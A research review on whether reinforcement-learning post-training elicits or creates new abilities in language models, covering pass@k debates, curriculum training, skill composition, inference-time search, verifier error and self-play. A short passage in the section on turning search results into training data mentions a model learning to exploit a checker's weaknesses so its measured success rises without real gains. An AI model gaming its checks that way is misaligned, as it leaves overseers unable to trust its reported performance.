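Qwen's developers haven't disclosed all its training data, so outsiders can't check which habits it picked up in pretraining. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by pretraining their own small models, with 150 million or 1 billion weights, on mixtures of public data. The mixtures included up to three sets of worked mathematics problems. Two sets had solutions written as code, each in its own recognisable style, and the third had solutions in ordinary English,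 so the researchers could tell which set an answer resembled.

They then rewarded the models for correct answers to grade-school problems. Within one pass through the problems, a 150-million-weight model that had learned all three styles was writing almost exclusively in one of them. Most of its gain in accuracy came during this switch. By the end of training, a majority vote over 64 answers was about 5 points more accurate, but pass@64 had fallen slightly.

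Reward training usually made models settle on the code style that worked best, but the mixture of pretraining data could lead them to settle on a worse one. One model initially wrote 62% of its answers in the first style and 28% in the second, and training made it settle on the second, which was more accurate. Zhao and colleagues then doubled the amount of first-style data in pretraining. The new model started with a similar split, and the second style was again more accurate, but training made it settle on the first. It ended up less accurate than the earlier model.

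With the same pretraining, a 150-million-weight model moved towards code, while a 1-billion-weight model moved towards ordinary English. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the larger model was better at solving problems without code.

Reward training did more than select a style, since it improved even a model that had seen only one set of solutions. Part of that improvement came from following the set's conventions more consistently. Training on grade-school problems also improved results on harder competition problems, so the models gained more than the answers to the practice questions.

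*Select and Improve* (2026) examines why a reasoning habit becomes more common during reward training. Its models had already learned two styles of reasoning, and each training problem suited one of them. Whether the problems were mixed 50:50, 75:25 or 90:10, the trained models reached nearly perfect accuracy, and the share of answers using each style closely matched the share of problems suited to it. The models had learned which style to use for which problem. So if a real model backtracks more often after reward training, the increase alone doesn't show that training taught it to backtrack. The model may just have encountered more problems where backtracking helps.

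### Lucky guesses and memorised problems

One objection to pass@k is that a model may get the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would have a 64% chance of hitting the answer to a given problem in 1,024 attempts. It would get about 19 of the 30 problems right, as many as the trained model in the comparison above. Lucky guesses may also help the base model more than the trained one, because its answers are more varied and cover more of the possible numbers.

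Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was getting correct answers by guessing. They first removed AIME problems that it could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the curves still followed the same pattern. Then they read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest remaining problems, those with a success rate below 5%. The base model had solved seven, and on five of the six they could judge, at least one solution was valid throughout. The trained model had a valid solution to four out of six. On the hardest grade-school problems, the base model had a valid solution to 24 of 25 and the trained model to 23 of 25.

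The AIME numbers are small, but according to the project's website, the pattern also held for programming, where a lucky guess is very unlikely to pass every unit test. Together, these checks make it hard to attribute the main result to lucky guesses.

Contamination is harder to rule out. If a base model has memorised a problem, it may produce the solution in one attempt out of 100 without being able to solve similar problems. Its pass@k then overstates its reasoning ability. Evidence from MATH-500 suggests this affected at least one of the Qwen models in the comparison. The programming problems were newer, from August 2024 to January 2025, which reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

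Some of the tests also left little room for new abilities to show up. On MATH-500, the Qwen2.5 base model had a pass@256 of 96.2%, so training could have raised that score by at most 3.8 points. A fair test of whether training creates new abilities needs plenty of problems that the base model fails even after many attempts.

### Once in a thousand attempts

A deeper criticism is that a model can't really solve a problem if it succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts. Wang and colleagues propose stricter thresholds. They count a problem as out of reach if the model's chance of solving it in one attempt is below about 2.3%, roughly the highest rate consistent with 128 failures in a row. They count it as feasible only if that chance is at least 12.5%, which means one expected success in eight attempts.

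The choice of threshold can change whether a model counts as having an ability. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, so it solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time. It would have about a 27% chance of finding a solution in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. Wang and colleagues would say that the model lacks the ability, but it would usually pass a test that allowed 1,024 attempts. If training then raises the success rate on each step to 70%, the model solves the problem about 17% of the time. Wang and colleagues call this a new capability, whereas Byrnes saw no new path to a solution in his similar twenty-step example.

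A real dispute also depended on the number of attempts allowed. The developers of AceReason-Nemotron, a reward-trained model, reported four AIME problems that it solved and that its starting model had failed in 64 attempts. Yue and colleagues kept sampling from the starting model, which solved three of the problems within 1,024 attempts and the fourth after 5,120. By the definition of capability creation used here, training had created an ability if the starting model is allowed 64 attempts per problem, but not if it is allowed 5,120.

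Even random typing would eventually produce a proof, so someone could always defend the elicitation claim by allowing more samples. Yue and colleagues answer that reward training can't find answers that are too improbable either, and that 128 or 1,024 samples is a meaningful budget because it is within practical reach.

That is reasonable for predicting what reward training can find, but much less useful for judging what people can do with a model. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker that picks out the one good answer. A mathematician with a proof checker can use a model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts by generating 1,000 answers. But a lawyer can't read 1,000 drafts of a contract to find the sound one, and an AI agent breaking into a computer network may be caught on its first failed attempt. For such uses, reliability matters as much as Byrnes stressed, so a high pass@1,000 in the base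 model is little reason to worry less about the trained one.

Qu (2026) argues in *Primitives and Paths* that whether rewards create abilities depends on the base model's state. If the base model already produces complete solutions occasionally, training can amplify them. If it has all the component skills but almost never combines them, training would have to teach the combination, and may fail if no complete solution ever turns up. If it lacks a component skill, it may need other training first. By this classification, most of the problems in the comparison by Yue and colleagues belong to the first group, since the base models solved most of them with enough samples, so one would expect amplification.

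### Model size, training length and the authors' own claims

Most of the evidence comes from models with at most 32 billion weights and from training runs of a few hundred steps. Leading developers use far larger models and much more reward training, and they rarely release the base models that outsiders would need to repeat the test. In their NeurIPS slides, Yue and colleagues report the same result from a preliminary test of Magistral Medium, a stronger reasoning model from mid-2025. That model has since fallen well behind, so this single test gives little basis for extrapolating.

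Yue and colleagues were more cautious than many of those who cite them. On their website, they deny claiming that reinforcement learning can't take a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, and they say that larger models and more training data might change the outcome. They also reject the conclusion that reward training is useless. In their slides, they say only that current reward training in the open-source community "may not yet" have produced an equivalent of AlphaGo's Move 37. They suggest better exploration, rewards for intermediate steps, and letting models interact with tools over many turns as possible ways forward.

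The website's summary goes further, saying the results prove that reward training improves sampling efficiency and not reasoning capacity. A comparison of particular models at particular budgets can't prove such a general claim, and some later training runs have raised pass@256 above the base model's.

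## Training experiments that go beyond the base model

Reward training tends to stall on the problems a model most needs to learn, because a model learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Several research groups have found ways around this, and some of their trained models solve problems that the starting models failed to solve in 128 or 256 attempts. Each result is stronger or weaker evidence against the elicitation claim depending on where the gain came from.

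### When every answer in a group fails

GRPO, the training algorithm in most of these experiments, samples a group of answers to each problem and gives every answer a score called its advantage:

advantage = (its reward − the group's average reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model gives eight answers to a problem and only one is correct. With a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others, the average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct answer then has an advantage of about 2.65, and each wrong answer has one of about −0.38. If all eight answers are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. (A small constant added to the standard deviation prevents division by zero.)

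Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group and prove that the same thing happens in a group of any size. It also happens when every answer is right, but then the model has little left to learn. If the model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that a group of eight contains both a success and a failure is

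1 − (1 − *p*)^8 − *p*^8.

This is about 99% when *p* is one half, 8% when *p* is one in 100, and 0.8% when *p* is one in 1,000. In the last case, training would go through about 125 groups on average before the problem had any effect.

One response is to train for longer, so that rare successes have more chances to occur. ProRL (2025), by Liu, Diao and others, tested this, and Cai and colleagues cite it as evidence that longer, carefully controlled reward training can widen the range of problems a model solves. Longer training alone is not enough, since pass@256 fell as training continued in experiments by Yue and colleagues.

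The proof covers only rewards on the problem itself, so a model may still get better at that problem by practising others.

### Practising single steps

Wang and colleagues tested this with four artificial systems of algebra, which they designed so that no model could have memorised the answers. In one, the model adds numbers written in a letter cipher. In another, it combines sequences of knitting instructions in which opposite instructions cancel out. They trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models on problems with a single operation, then tested them on chains of two to five operations.

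The starting models had failed some of these chains in all 128 attempts. After training, the models solved 22.6% of those chains in at least one of every eight attempts, which is Wang and colleagues' threshold for calling a chain feasible. The models' success rate on these newly feasible chains averaged about 60%, though they had never earned a reward for completing a chain. Accuracy on whole chains closely tracked the product of the accuracies on their steps, so most of the gain apparently came from making fewer mistakes on each step.

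The training created a new capability, as measured within a limit of 128 attempts, even though the models learned no new way of combining steps. Most of them had already received instruction training and probably knew how to work through a chain of steps. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models noticeably worse at some operations they had previously done well.

### Learning to combine skills

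Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that reward training can also teach a model to combine skills that it has only used separately. Their models had to predict how a function would change a string of characters. The researchers first taught the models individual functions, withholding problems that applied one function to the result of another. Reward training then taught the models to solve those problems, and Qu notes that what they learned carried over to new settings.

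*Select and Improve* reports a conflicting result. Each problem chained together calculations in a finite field, a number system with finitely many elements. Reward training taught models to solve problems with three to five parts if they had already seen worked examples with two. Without those examples, models didn't improve at all, even though they could do each part separately.

An experiment by Qu may explain the difference. It used two operations on five-digit strings: F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. For example, F turns 12345 into 23451, and G then turns 23451 into 53451. Qu taught these operations to three small models in different ways, gave them all the same reward training, and tested them on new problems that required both operations. The table gives the success rate on a single attempt before and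 after reward training.

| What the model had practised | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, plus 100 combined examples | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| F and G, plus 300 combined examples | 75% → 99% | 96% → 99% | 19% → 87% |

After practising F and G only separately, all three models could do each almost perfectly, but only Gemma learned to combine them. Qu then found in Gemma's training logs that, before reward training, the model had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. These few successes were apparently enough to get learning started. Once the models had practised on 100 combined examples, reward training helped all three, and the Qwen3 model's pass@64 also rose, from 18% to 48%.

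So a model may need to combine the skills successfully on occasion before rewards can teach it to do so reliably. This could reconcile the results of Yuan and colleagues with those of *Select and Improve* if Yuan's models sometimes succeeded by chance, but Qu's experiment didn't test those models.

Results on more varied tasks depend on how the skills are combined. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. Reward-trained models could handle more numbers than they had practised with and found solutions with unfamiliar structures, but some lopsided structures remained difficult.

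In *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025), a small model learned to write programs that simulate moving objects. Its share of fully correct programs rose from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations of motions, such as a box that both rotates and moves, but stayed near zero on qualitatively new kinds of motion. Combining skills was harder in mathematics. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two skills but nearly always failed problems that required both. *RL Grokking Recipe* suggests that a programmer can merge two pieces of code fairly directly, while a mathematical problem may require a new line of reasoning to connect the skills.

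*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) concludes that training on separate skills may not prepare a model to combine them, whereas training on combined tasks also improves the separate skills. It therefore recommends prioritizing longer tasks with checkable results, even though separate skills are easier to supervise.

### A little help from a teacher

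Cai and colleagues looked for problems where reward training gets stuck and gave their models help with a few of them. For each model, they sampled 256 answers to each of about 1,950 mathematics problems and recorded how many attempts the first correct one took, then repeated this with different random seeds. They picked 20 to 43 problems that the model had solved only after more than 32 attempts or hadn't solved at all. A teacher model wrote solutions to these, checking its work halfway through and considering another method before giving the answer.

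They fine-tuned the model on these solutions, then trained it with GRPO on problems near the limit of its ability. These usually included enough easier problems for some attempts to earn rewards. They went through the whole process three times with each of five models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

Averaged over the models and three tests (the 2024 AIME, the 2025 AIME and MATH-500), pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models. Ordinary reward training lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed to solve 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it, and the trained models solved 226 of these. The total unsolved fell only to 350, so the trained models must have failed 38 that the starting models had solved.

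Part of the gain probably comes from imitation. Each model learned from a total of between 60 and 103 teacher solutions, and Yue and colleagues had already found that imitating a stronger model can extend the range of problems a model solves. Cai and colleagues didn't test their curriculum without the teacher's solutions, or the solutions without the reward training, so it's unclear how much each contributed. A laboratory with the world's best model would have no stronger model to use as a teacher. It could ask people to write the solutions, but only to problems that people can solve.

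Some of the scores also look strange. Before training, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a newer model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, solved only 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems with 256 attempts at each, while the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 46.7%. The test conditions may have hidden some of the starting models' ability, for instance by cutting off long answers. If so, training may have recovered abilities the models already had. On Qwen3-8B, ordinary reward training without a teacher raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 12.2% to 36.7%, more than the curriculum did. That gain could reflect new abilities or another starting score that was measured poorly.

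The reported numbers aren't always consistent either. The main results give one trained model a single-attempt score of 63.9% on MATH-500, but an appendix gives 46.1% for one attempt and 63.9% for two. Each AIME has only 30 problems, so solving one more raises a model's score on that test by 3.3 points. The study is good evidence that targeted help can get a stalled model improving again, but its average gain of 9.8 points is a rough figure.

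### Search agents that improve at every number of attempts

Databricks, a data and AI company, used reward training in *KARL* (2026) to improve agents that search large collections of documents. The starting model, GLM 4.5 Air, made most of its own training material. It explored the documents, wrote questions with reference answers, and tried to answer each question eight times. The developers discarded questions that it always or never answered correctly and used other models to remove ambiguous questions and wrong reference answers.

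One version was trained to write biomedical reports, each scored by the share of required facts it included. Over three rounds of training, its average score on a single attempt rose from 66 to 85 out of 100. The best score among *k* attempts also rose at every *k* tested, up to 16. On average, the better of two attempts by the trained model scored higher than the best of 16 by the starting model. Unlike the models in the curriculum study, it hadn't copied solutions from a stronger model.

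However, in the experiments by Yue and colleagues, base models overtook their trained versions only after tens or hundreds of attempts. A test that stops at 16 attempts can't rule out that the base model would overtake the trained one if given more.

The same limit affects a result from a second version of the agent, which learned to identify a person or thing from clues scattered across many documents. The developers tested it on questions that they had left out of training and that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts. The trained model answered 37.2% of these correctly at least once in 16 attempts. But a model with a 5% chance of answering a question correctly on each attempt has a 44% chance of failing all 16, and then a 56% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 more without further training. Some of the 37.2% may therefore be luck, though luck is unlikely to explain the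 rise in the average benchmark score from 44.7 to 59.6.

Much of the improvement came from better note-taking. During a long search, the agent has to replace its history with a shorter summary whenever the history gets too long. The developers tested different combinations of models for searching and summarising:

| Model doing the search | Starting model's summaries | Trained model's summaries |
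|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44% | 54% |
| Trained model | 46% | 57% |

Better summaries added 10 or 11 points, while better searching added 2 or 3. The starting model could already write summaries, and training taught it what to keep for this kind of search. This is close to what the elicitation claim predicts, although the trained agent found answers its predecessor had missed in 16 attempts.

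### Agreeing on what counts as a new ability

The disagreement is partly about words. In *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, Li and Liu (2026) distinguish elicitation from creation using a model's "accessible support", meaning everything it can practically produce with limited sampling, search and training. Elicitation changes the probabilities of behaviours within that range, and creation extends the range. They argue that supervised fine-tuning can create an ability if its examples come from a search that found something new, and that reinforcement learning can merely elicit one, so the name of the training method doesn't determine which has occurred.

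They also warn against treating a sudden improvement as evidence that training created a new ability. A small change in the rewards, or in the penalty for moving away from the base model, can make a rare good answer common. A benchmark score may then jump even though the base model already gave that answer occasionally.

Some answers depend on a long series of unlikely steps, which Li and Liu compare to a barrier. They think getting past it requires something more than changing the probabilities of existing answers, such as a search that saves promising partial solutions, rewards for useful steps, or tools that supply new information. *KARL*'s agents had a search tool, and the curriculum study had a teacher. But the models of Wang and colleagues had no such help and still learned to complete chains they had failed 128 times, by becoming more accurate at single steps. This result doesn't fit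 well into Li and Liu's scheme, and they report no experiments of their own.

Qu predicts the effects of reward training from how often the starting model produces a complete solution and how reliably it carries out each step when given the preceding result. The second measurement is the reliability of the least reliable step. If both measurements are high, Qu expects training to improve pass@1 much more than pass@k at large *k*. If only the second is high, Qu expects successful training to improve both pass@1 and pass@k at large *k*.

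In Qu's experiment, occasional complete solutions predicted the results of reward training better than skill at individual steps did. Some models that had practised F alone and then seen 300 combined examples scored 1% or less on G by itself. Yet after reward training, they solved 17% to 40% of problems that required G. Qu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether measuring the steps improves predictions. Measuring complete solutions also requires care, because Gemma had failed every test problem in 64 attempts and had succeeded only on training problems.

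### What remains untested in the largest models

Qu's models had between 1 and 2 billion weights, and the largest in the study by Wang and colleagues had 12 billion. *KARL* used a larger model, but it had already received further training, so the comparison doesn't show what the original base model could do.

Outsiders can't repeat these tests on the leading systems, because their developers publish neither the base models nor the logs of their reward training. For a convincing test, researchers would sample the base model thousands of times on problems with a reliable checker, then repeat this after reward training. They would use the logs to see when the model first earned a reward on each problem and whether it had learned from solutions written by people or other models. Comparing two released products can't replace this, because they may also differ in pretraining data, teachers and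 tools.

Larger models could change the results in either direction. A stronger base model will solve more of its training problems at least occasionally, which leaves fewer zero-advantage groups and lets it learn more from rewards. But the more problems it can already solve with repeated sampling, the more of its later improvement counts as elicitation. Developers who can afford longer runs and larger groups can also find rarer successes.

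The researchers in these experiments also knew the answers to the problems they set, so a model could greatly surpass its starting point on them without doing anything that people can't. On an unsolved research problem, every answer in a group may fail for a very long time, and there may be no teacher who can help.

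## Experiments on longer reasoning and search at the time of use

Inference-time search uses more computation on a problem without changing the model's weights. Even if learning from human text limits what a model can do in one quick attempt, the model may exceed that limit with 10,000 attempts or one very long one.

### How the methods work

The simplest method is to let the model write more before it answers, since each extra token adds another round of computation. The model can then build on its earlier results, or detect a mistake and try another approach.

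Repeated sampling runs the model many times on the same problem. This gives rare solutions more chances to appear, but the user then has to choose among the answers. Majority voting picks the most common one. It needs no verifier and removes scattered mistakes, much as a low temperature does, but it never picks a correct answer that is rarer than some wrong one. A verifier can find the rare correct answer by accepting or rejecting each answer, or by scoring them all so the user can take the best.

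Guided search checks the work before reaching a final answer. In a tree search, the model proposes several next steps, a scoring function rates them, and the program extends the most promising ones and backtracks when they fail. AlphaGo chose its moves with a search of this kind. An evolutionary search works on whole solutions, such as computer programs. It scores a set of them, keeps the best, has the model alter or combine those, and repeats. Both methods can find solutions that the model would almost never write in a single attempt, provided that the scores favor unfinished or imperfect work that can lead to a good solution.

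### How a checker's mistakes limit search

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average, so that 1,000 attempts have a 63% chance of including a correct answer. Suppose also that a checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of the wrong ones. From 1,000 attempts, the checker will accept an average of one correct answer and about ten wrong ones, so a user who picks an accepted answer at random will be right about one time in 11.

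Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives an exact formula for this. Let *p* be the chance that an answer is correct, *t* the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The chance that it accepts any given answer is then *s* = *tp* + *f*(1 − *p*). After *N* attempts, the chance of submitting a correct answer is

(*tp* ÷ *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*).

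The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct, doesn't change, so it sets the ceiling. For the model in the example, the formula gives these chances of success:

| Wrong answers accepted | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 10,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 9% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 43% | 50% |
| 0.01% | 9% | 61% | 91% |
| None | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |

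With the worst checker, going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000 gains nothing.

Running that checker twice would cut its false acceptances from 1% to 0.01% if the two verdicts were independent, but a checker that accepts a wrong answer once tends to accept it again. In data that Iyengar analysed, eight language models judged answers to the MATH-500 problems, and a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Taking the majority of nine verdicts instead of one changed the success rate on MATH-500 by at most 0.3 points. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it raised the rate by up to 4.8 points.

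### Repeated sampling in practice

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how much repeated sampling improved the results of models of that time. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues with unit tests, an openly available DeepSeek model solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt at each and 56% with 250. The best system then known solved 43% with one attempt. Repeated sampling from a cheaper model could also save money. Five attempts per issue by the DeepSeek model solved 29.6% for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39.

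Without a good checker, most of the benefit of extra attempts disappeared. On 128 competition mathematics problems, a small Llama model gave at least one correct answer to 82.9% within 100 attempts and to 98.4% within 10,000. When majority voting or models that scored the answers were used to choose one, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

Unit tests are imperfect checkers too. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, ran a much larger set of tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's standard tests. Programs from weaker models failed the larger set more often. For some of these models, the share of passing programs that worked was lower than GPT-4o's success rate on a single attempt, so no number of attempts would have let them catch up.

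Stroebl and colleagues also assigned a penalty to each wrong program that passed the tests. The best number of attempts was then often below ten, even if computation was free. A problem that takes many attempts is usually hard, and on hard problems a program that passes the tests is more likely to be wrong.

A stronger model's mistakes are harder to catch. Iyengar found that 31% of GPT-4o's wrong programs passed the standard tests, compared with only 1.5% of those by Vicuna-7B, a much weaker model. GPT-4o's passing programs can still be more reliable, because it writes fewer wrong ones. But a fixed test catches a smaller share of mistakes as models improve, which is a problem for anyone hoping to check the work of a system more capable than they are.

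### Getting more from a base model without training

If reward training mostly makes good answers more probable, a better way of sampling from the base model might do the same. Karan and Du (2025) tested this in *Reasoning with Sampling*, using a method now called power sampling. It raises the probability of each complete answer to a power (they used the fourth) and samples from the rescaled probabilities. It uses no training and no checker.

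Lowering the temperature sharpens the probabilities one token at a time, which can give a different result from power sampling. Suppose a program can reach one answer through step A, with a probability of 40%, or either of two answers through step B, with a probability of 30% each. At a temperature of 0.25, the program raises the probabilities of the first steps, 0.4 and 0.6, to the fourth power, and so chooses B 84% of the time. Power sampling raises the probabilities of the whole solutions, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, to the fourth power, and so chooses A 61% of the time. Power sampling favours steps that lead to one very probable answer over steps that lead to several less probable ones.

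No program can list every possible answer, so power sampling works by repeated revision. The program picks a random point in a draft, has the model rewrite everything after it, and decides at random whether to keep the new version, with odds that favour more probable text. This took about nine times as many tokens as an ordinary answer. Karan and Du report these scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| | MATH-500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA |
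|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reward training on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reward training on mathematics and science and did better on programming, which the reward training hadn't covered. This supports the elicitation claim. However, low temperature alone produced most of the gain, and the model tested was the one that had apparently memorised many of the MATH-500 problems. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) have since reported, in *Sample Where You Struggle*, similar or better accuracy at up to 12.6 times the speed, by concentrating the rewriting where the model's prediction of the next token is uncertain.

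A later comparison was much less favourable to power sampling. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested three base models alongside their reward-trained versions. On MATH-500, power sampling closed only 18% to 27% of the gap between them. This differs from the earlier result partly because they measured the gap from a base model already sampled at a fairly low temperature. On the harder AIME problems, power sampling brought no consistent gain for the two models they tried. Long answers seem to cause trouble, since the share of AIME responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

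Zhang and colleagues then let the trained model pick the next token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, and let the base model write everything else. The trained model supplied about 4% of the tokens. Accuracy on 120 AIME problems rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just making the base model begin with "Alright", as the trained model did, raised accuracy to 13.2%. The trained model also wrote "Wait" often, but a fixed rule that inserted the word into the base model's answers lowered accuracy to 4.5%.

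The trained model's advantage therefore seems to come from a few well-timed choices. That fits Byrnes's view that reward training teaches a model when to use moves it already has. It also means that sampling from the base model's own probabilities, at least by this method, doesn't recover everything that training adds.

### Several models and a judge

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns the first of each pair into the second, and has two guesses to apply it correctly to a new grid. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a search program that Johan Land, an independent researcher, built for these puzzles. The program collected up to 29 candidate answers per grid from GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. In some runs the models read the grids as text, in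 some they looked at pictures of them, and in others they wrote code to transform them. GPT-5.2 then read all the reasoning side by side and ranked the answers. It did this three times, and the program combined the rankings.

On the semi-private test run by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, Land's program scored 72.9% at a cost of $38.99 per puzzle. GPT-5.2 Pro, the best single model at the time, scored 54.2% at $15.72. Land's program had the highest score on the leaderboard in February 2026, but newer single models were narrowing the gap at much lower cost. At least two people had solved each puzzle, so the program still fell short of what people had collectively achieved.

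On the public puzzles, the program generated at least one correct candidate for 144 of the 167 test grids but solved only 128. Of the 39 it missed, 17 had a correct candidate that it failed to choose and 22 had none. Majority voting would have solved eight fewer grids than the program did. On one grid, 12 candidates agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, but the judge picked the only correct candidate. On a second grid, all 29 candidates were wrong, and the judge assembled the right answer from parts of them. The judge proposed its own answer 17 times, but only this one added a solved grid.

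### Reasoning length, memory and cost

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with unfamiliar games that come without instructions, and its score takes into account how many actions a player needs. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to keep. Its Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the model's score and the total cost of the test at six levels of reasoning effort:

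| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, each increase in effort from low upwards raised the score, but by less each time, first by 21 points, then by 16, 5 and 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes such levelling off as typical. Surprisingly, maximum effort cost the least, perhaps because better planning avoided enough wasted moves to offset the cost of the extra reasoning. A small amount of reasoning scored lower than none, so more reasoning doesn't always raise the score, even within one model.

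With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort hardly affected the score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the model scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in this harness than at maximum effort in the standard one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similarly large effect for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A low score can therefore come from the surrounding software, and changing a setting may remove an apparent ceiling.

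At maximum effort with the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. The players were members of the public, and ARC Prize hadn't selected them for skill at puzzles. The result puts Astra above the typical person at these games but doesn't compare it with the best players.

### What search can add to a model

Like the elicitation claim, the claim that search only uncovers what the model already contains means little without a budget for attempts, because, as Brown and colleagues note, unlimited samples would eventually include a solution to every problem. Many people who accept these results still make this claim about search. At ten cents an attempt, an answer that the model writes once in 1,000 attempts costs about $100 to find, and one that it writes once in a billion costs about $100 million. The Pythia models, which had probably seen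 little code in training, solved no programming-contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

Within a realistic budget, power sampling made one base model more reliable on problems it could already solve but didn't enable it to solve a wider range. When Zhang and colleagues gave the model eight attempts at each MATH-500 problem, it solved 400 of the 500 with power sampling and 408 with ordinary sampling.

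The claim fits less well when each step changes what the model can do next. For example, a model that works through a long multiplication takes only familiar steps but can reach a product it would almost never guess outright. A search can also bring in outside information. Astra had to discover the rules of each game by playing it, and a program that runs code or an experiment gets results that weren't in the model's weights. In these cases the system reaches conclusions that weren't in its training text, although people may be able to reach them too.

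Errors accumulate in long chains of reasoning. If each step is right 99% of the time and one mistake ruins the result, a chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about once in 23,000 tries. If a check after each step catches 95% of the errors and never rejects a correct step, and the model redoes any step that fails the check, the chance of success rises to about 60%.

Land saw signs of this weakness in the puzzles for which no candidate was right. Many of these puzzles seemed to need a long series of steps, each depending on the last, and the models tended to take shortcuts. How far chained reasoning can go beyond what people have concluded therefore depends heavily on whether something can check the steps. Formal mathematics is promising for new results partly because a program can check every line of a proof.

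### When search results become training data

Search takes a lot of computation, and it has to be repeated for every problem. A developer can instead train the model on the answers from past searches that the checker accepted. If this works, the model can find in one attempt answers that used to take hundreds, and the next search starts with a better model. AlphaGo's successors improved by learning from their own tree searches. This weakens the data claim, since machines can keep producing such examples after the supply of new human text runs out.

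However, the checker's mistakes now enter the training data. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the share of accepted answers that are wrong when the checker accepts every correct answer:

*f*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If the checker accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong for a problem that the model solves half the time, and about 91% are wrong for one that it solves once in 1,000 attempts. The data is therefore worst for the problems from which the model has most to learn. Drawing more samples per problem can make the data worse, because more of the problems that the model almost always fails will then contribute an accepted answer.

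*NOVA* (2026) calls the long-run danger a contamination trap. Wrong answers that get into the training data make the model more likely to write similar ones, which can pass the same check and enter the next round. Stroebl and colleagues warn that a model trained this way may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of solving the task. Its measured success would keep rising even if its real ability had stopped improving.

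A proof checker almost never accepts a wrong proof, so a developer can repeat the cycle on harder and harder problems until correct answers become too rare to find. For a legal strategy or a new theory of history, the best available check is usually a person's judgement, so the cycle could stall near the point where people can no longer tell a good answer from a convincing bad one. This ceiling would be related to human ability, but it would come from the checking rather than from learning by imitation.

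## The record of self-play in Go and chess

In Go and chess, the rules decide who won, so the result of a game can be checked without error. Programs that repeatedly searched for moves and trained on the results became far stronger than the best human players. Like language models, the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol began by imitating people, although those who find language models reassuring often contrast them with these programs.

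### From human games to self-play

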